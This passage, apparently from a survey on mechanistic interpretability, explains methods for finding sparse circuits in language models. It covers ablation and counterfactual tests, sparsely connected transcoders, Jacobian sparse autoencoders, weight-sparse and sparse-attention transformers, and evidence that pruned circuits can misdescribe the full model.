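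A contrastive pair takes little compute, since it needs only a second graph, but someone has to know which contrast to try. The comparison also misses any feature that is off on both prompts, and it can return too many candidates. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* compared Jordan and Batkin in a base model, which has no default refusal, and found 4,697 transcoder features active only for Jordan. Ablating them all lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but ablating the same number of random features had about the same effect.

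Ablating active features one at a time requires no such guess. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) ablated 120 features one at a time in a model of gene activity in cells, measured every feature in later layers, and found 52,116 significant effects. About 20% were increases, which the paper attributes to release from suppression. An increase alone doesn't show that the ablated feature suppressed the other one directly, because the effect may have passed through features in between.

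The 20-token prompt considered earlier has about 1,760 active features, so this method would take about 1,760 runs of the model. Each run could also switch on any of millions of inactive features, and most of those changes might be unrelated to the answer.

Counterfactual scores for direct connections don't require separate runs, but they require many more calculations than coactivation scores. Coactivation scores cover only pairs of active features, fewer than 4,000 per token for the largest 18L transcoder. Counterfactual scores also cover inactive targets. If about half of the 10 million features lie in layers after a typical source, 88 active sources have about 440 million possible targets per token, more than 100,000 times as many pairs. Unlike the simpler effectiveness formula, the counterfactual formula also can't separate the weight from an average over the data, so the calculation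 has to be repeated on every token where the source is active. This was manageable in the one-layer model because only one token and one position are active at a time on the direct path into the features.

Single ablations and counterfactual scores miss redundant suppressors. Suppose a "known entity" feature and a "known answer" feature each contribute −5 to a "can't answer" feature that otherwise receives +3, for a total of −7. Removing either one leaves −2, so the "can't answer" feature stays off and each suppressor gets a score of zero. Removing both turns the feature on. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes this as a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which can miss causes when each is sufficient by itself.

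Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call such an arrangement an OR gate. Rather than test every combination, they add a reverse test, which starts without the candidate causes and restores them one at a time. In the example, the feature starts at 3, and restoring either suppressor turns it off, so the test finds both. The Batkin prompt is a similar starting point, and activating the "known answer" features there is a test of this kind, though they are activated unnaturally strongly.

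The reverse test can also miss causes if they work only together. For example, two inputs of 0.6 can activate a feature with a threshold of 1, but neither is enough alone. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two tests, using removal to find causes that are jointly necessary and restoration to find those that are separately sufficient. The combination works only if the two searches are equally strict. Otherwise, an ordinary additive connection can pass one test and fail the other, and the method will misclassify it as part of a gate.

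## Pythia-70M and sparse transformers: training for few connections

The scores for the one-layer transformer had no gap in which to place a cutoff. An alternative is to penalize connections during training so that most of them end up exactly zero. Researchers have tried this with both the features that describe a model and the model itself.

### A learned mask on virtual weights

A transcoder is trained to reconstruct accurately with few active features, but not to have few connections between features. As a result, a feature typically depends slightly on many earlier features, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

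Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders remove this tail with a learned mask. In a version from 2025 for the six-layer model Pythia-70M, every layer has a cross-layer transcoder for its MLP output and a sparse autoencoder for its attention output. The activation of a feature t is

a(t) = φ( Σ M(s, t) × V(s, t) × a(s) ), where the sum runs over earlier features s.

Here V is the virtual weight, φ is the activation function, and the mask M is 1 for a connected pair of features and 0 for any other pair. If the path runs through attention, the product also includes the attention scores. The mask doesn't depend on the prompt, so two features are either always connected or never connected. Attention patterns and normalization factors still come from the original model, and every feature keeps a direct input from the token embeddings.

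A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. The method therefore stores an adjustable number for each pair, applies a sigmoid function to it, and sets M to 1 if the result exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A stored value of 0.2 gives 0.55, so the connection is on. If training lowers the value to −0.1, the result is 0.475 and the connection switches off. The method calculates the gradient as if the mask were the sigmoid's output, so later steps can switch the connection back on.

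Each training step runs the transcoders in two modes. In the ordinary mode, features read the original model's activations. In the sparse mode, they receive input only through the mask. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the reconstruction error in the ordinary mode
- the reconstruction error in the sparse mode
- a faithfulness term, which is meant to keep the sparse connections close to the original model's circuits
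- a penalty on the mask, which grows with the number of connections

The sparse mode alone would be hard to train because errors in early layers corrupt the input to later ones. It could also learn to reproduce the right activations by a different mechanism. The ordinary mode limits this, since each of its features reads directly from the original model.

Raising the mask penalty gave transcoders with fewer connections and larger reconstruction errors. The error stayed high even with every connection switched on, because the sparse mode has no error nodes to correct it. In one run, the median feature had about 100 connections. Many of the features inspected had a recognizable meaning, such as capitalized words after "of", function definitions, or the education section of a biography, but at least one had no discernible pattern. The "of" feature had 169 incoming connections, which is still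 a lot to read. Nobody compared these connections with the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, so it isn't clear that the mask made the features easier to understand.

Many features also died, meaning they never activated on about a million test tokens. The dictionaries had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so if fewer than one in eight survive, there are fewer live features than dimensions. Similar numbers died in ordinary transcoders trained the same way, which suggests a basic training problem, but even more died in the sparse mode.

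Memory is a harder obstacle, because the method stores a number for every pair of features in different layers. For a transcoder with 10 million features, that would mean tens of trillions of numbers. One proposed solution is to train without a mask at first, use coactivation to pick perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature, and learn a mask only for those. But selecting by coactivation would exclude connections that always keep a feature from activating, which a full mask could in principle retain.

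The mask also can't make up for a poor choice of features. If a transcoder has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to animals may need hundreds of connections.

### Penalizing the Jacobian

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, encouraged sparse connections without a mask. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output. Their penalty applies to the Jacobian, a table of how much each output feature changes for a small change in each input feature:

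penalty = (λ/k²) × Σ |J(i, j)|

where k is the number of features active on each side and λ sets the strength. With 32,000 features on each side, the full table has about a billion entries per token. With k = 32, only 1,024 of them can be nonzero, so the calculation is manageable. Training a pair took 72 minutes in one test, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder.

The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobians, with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality at the best setting. The Jacobians were much sparser for trained language models than for ones with random weights. This suggests that the method finds some structure the models learned, since otherwise the Jacobians for the random models should have been as sparse.

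But the penalty produces small entries instead of exact zeros, so Farnik and colleagues still need a cutoff to count connections, which they set at 0.01 in one comparison. The large entries can also differ from one token to the next, whereas a mask keeps the same connections for every token.

The two penalties treat weak connections differently. The Jacobian penalty adds up the sizes of the entries, so a hundred entries of 0.01 add as much to it as one entry of 1. A penalty on the number of connections is a hundred times larger for the hundred weak entries than for the single strong one. It is therefore better at removing weak connections, including any that are functional.

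### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most of the ordinary weights are zero. The models, developed at OpenAI, predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 for the sparsest models.

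This is a cutoff on weight size, which works badly on a finished model. It does less damage during training because the remaining weights can adjust to each removal. A deleted weight can also return if the next update makes it large enough.

Sparse weights leave most pairs of neurons with no direct connection. Suppose one neuron writes to four of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions and a later neuron reads from four, all chosen at random. They have about a 0.8% chance of sharing a dimension, and if they share none, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero.

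To find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes, meaning individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. They trained the mask to minimize the task loss combined with the number of nodes kept, and fixed each removed node at its average activation over the training data. They accepted a circuit when its task loss fell to 0.15, a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

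Circuit size here is the number of nonzero weights between surviving nodes. By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the matching closing mark. The main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the task uses fewer than a quarter of them.

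A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. From this account, the researchers predicted that a long nested list would lower the average and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both kinds of input made the unpruned model give the wrong answer. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than its low task loss, because the pruning had not used such inputs.

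A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same capability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge.

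Because sparse models take a lot of compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These tests show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they process it through the same connections.

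### Sparse attention in existing models

Sparsity costs less if it applies only to attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took models that were already trained and added a gate to every connection between two token positions in every attention head. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the two tokens, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. Further training then minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's loss:

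| Model | Original loss | Limit | Final loss | Attention edges left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The rise for OLMo lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5%. The sparse model scored close to the original on a range of standard benchmarks.

Circuits also became smaller. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine attention heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer, while the original needed 61. Across the tasks tested, circuits in the sparse models had 5 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

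Sparse attention also makes edges in attribution graphs easier to explain. An edge between features at different token positions may combine paths through dozens of heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" promote the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original.

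The gates don't change the virtual weights between features at the same position, which can be as dense as before. A closed gate shows only that the retrained model doesn't need that connection. The original may have relied on it, and the additional training may have moved the computation elsewhere. Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse models to match the originals' predictions, but this doesn't rule out such a change.

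### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked understandable. Further tests showed that some of these circuits did not describe what the models were doing.

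One task was to complete sentences like "when rita went to the woods," with the right pronoun. Drori replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The same pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the larger size was some sign of a problem, but a circuit of 30 nodes would not normally look suspicious.

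Even a circuit for a real task could work differently from the full model. When the full model predicts a pronoun, one attention head attends mainly to the name, but in the pruned circuit the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the nodes this head copies from are active almost only on names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

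Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit can predict the final pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method also works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used only the second method and gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

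Pruning can produce such circuits because it searches a huge number of combinations. Even with only 1,000 nodes, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30. The search favors small sets that give the desired answers on the task, but it doesn't require them to work the way the full model does.

Because nodes can cancel each other out, the search has many ways to build a circuit from the model's own nodes that behaves in a way the full model doesn't. Suppose that after a female name, one node adds 3 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 3. Together they have no effect in the full model. If the search keeps the first node and removes the second, the circuit predicts "when" after female names.

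Normalization can also help a small circuit. Suppose the final residual stream has length 10 in the full model, with a component of 2 towards the right answer. After normalization to length 1, the component is 0.2. A circuit whose final stream has length 1 and a component of 0.5 keeps its 0.5 after normalization, so it predicts the answer more strongly than the full model even though its original component was only a quarter as large. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at their values in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. In one model they also generalized better to sentences with matching genders, but in another they generalized worse, so normalization can't be the whole problem.

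These results are less direct evidence against the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who set removed nodes to their average activation. Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, and later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, however, the circuit for the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which removed nodes can take any value they have in ordinary text.

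Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit severely harms the full model's performance on the task. This may not hold for all weight-sparse models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 small and found circuits for four tasks. For two of them, removing the circuit made almost no difference or even improved performance. They trained this model to compare sparse training with their own method, which splits a finished model's weights into sparse factors. They left out the limit on active neurons that Gao and colleagues use.

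A reader of Drori's post suggested a stricter form of pruning, in which an adversary restores the removed nodes that do the most damage. In the example above, the adversary would restore the node that subtracts 3, and the false circuit would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same kind of test on the small graph for "The princess lost". Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because researchers don't prune them by optimizing the task loss directly, but says somebody should check.

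Drori's results concern the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. The model's zero weights are still zero whether or not a circuit found in it is faithful.

### Where the threshold goes

An exact zero settles whether a direct connection exists. It contributes nothing on any input, so there is no long tail of such connections that could add up to something important. What remains is the decision about how many connections to allow, which researchers now make before or during training:

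| Method | What becomes zero | What sets how many remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Virtual weights | The strength of the mask penalty |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The model's own weights | A chosen fraction of each matrix |
| Sparse attention | Connections between token positions | The highest acceptable loss |

A penalty on connections acts as a threshold, because training tends to keep a connection only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds. Suppose each connection adds 0.001 to the training loss. Training then tends to keep one strong connection that lowers the prediction loss by 0.005. Twenty weak connections that together lower it by 0.01 would add 0.02 in penalties, so training tends to remove them, although as a group they lower the prediction loss twice as much as the strong one. Unlike pruning, training can also rearrange the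 features so that fewer connections serve the same function.

The penalty also discourages connections that matter only for rare behaviour. A connection that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a million lowers the average loss by only 0.000002, far less than the penalty in this example.

If a weight-sparse transformer loses a useful connection, it also loses the behaviour that connection supported, and its predictions get worse, unless it learns another way to produce the behaviour. A sparsely connected transcoder only describes another model, so if its mask removes the connection, the original model still has the behaviour, but the description omits it or attributes it to other features.

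Even among the few weights left in a sparse transformer, the weak ones are the hardest to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and found the tokens where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

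On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and for 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. The figure was 1.5% for Drori's comparable dense model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss had a reliable rule. Reliable rules were less common for weights with very small effects. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that these weights may give too little signal to describe, or may do something that a rule about nearby tokens can't express.
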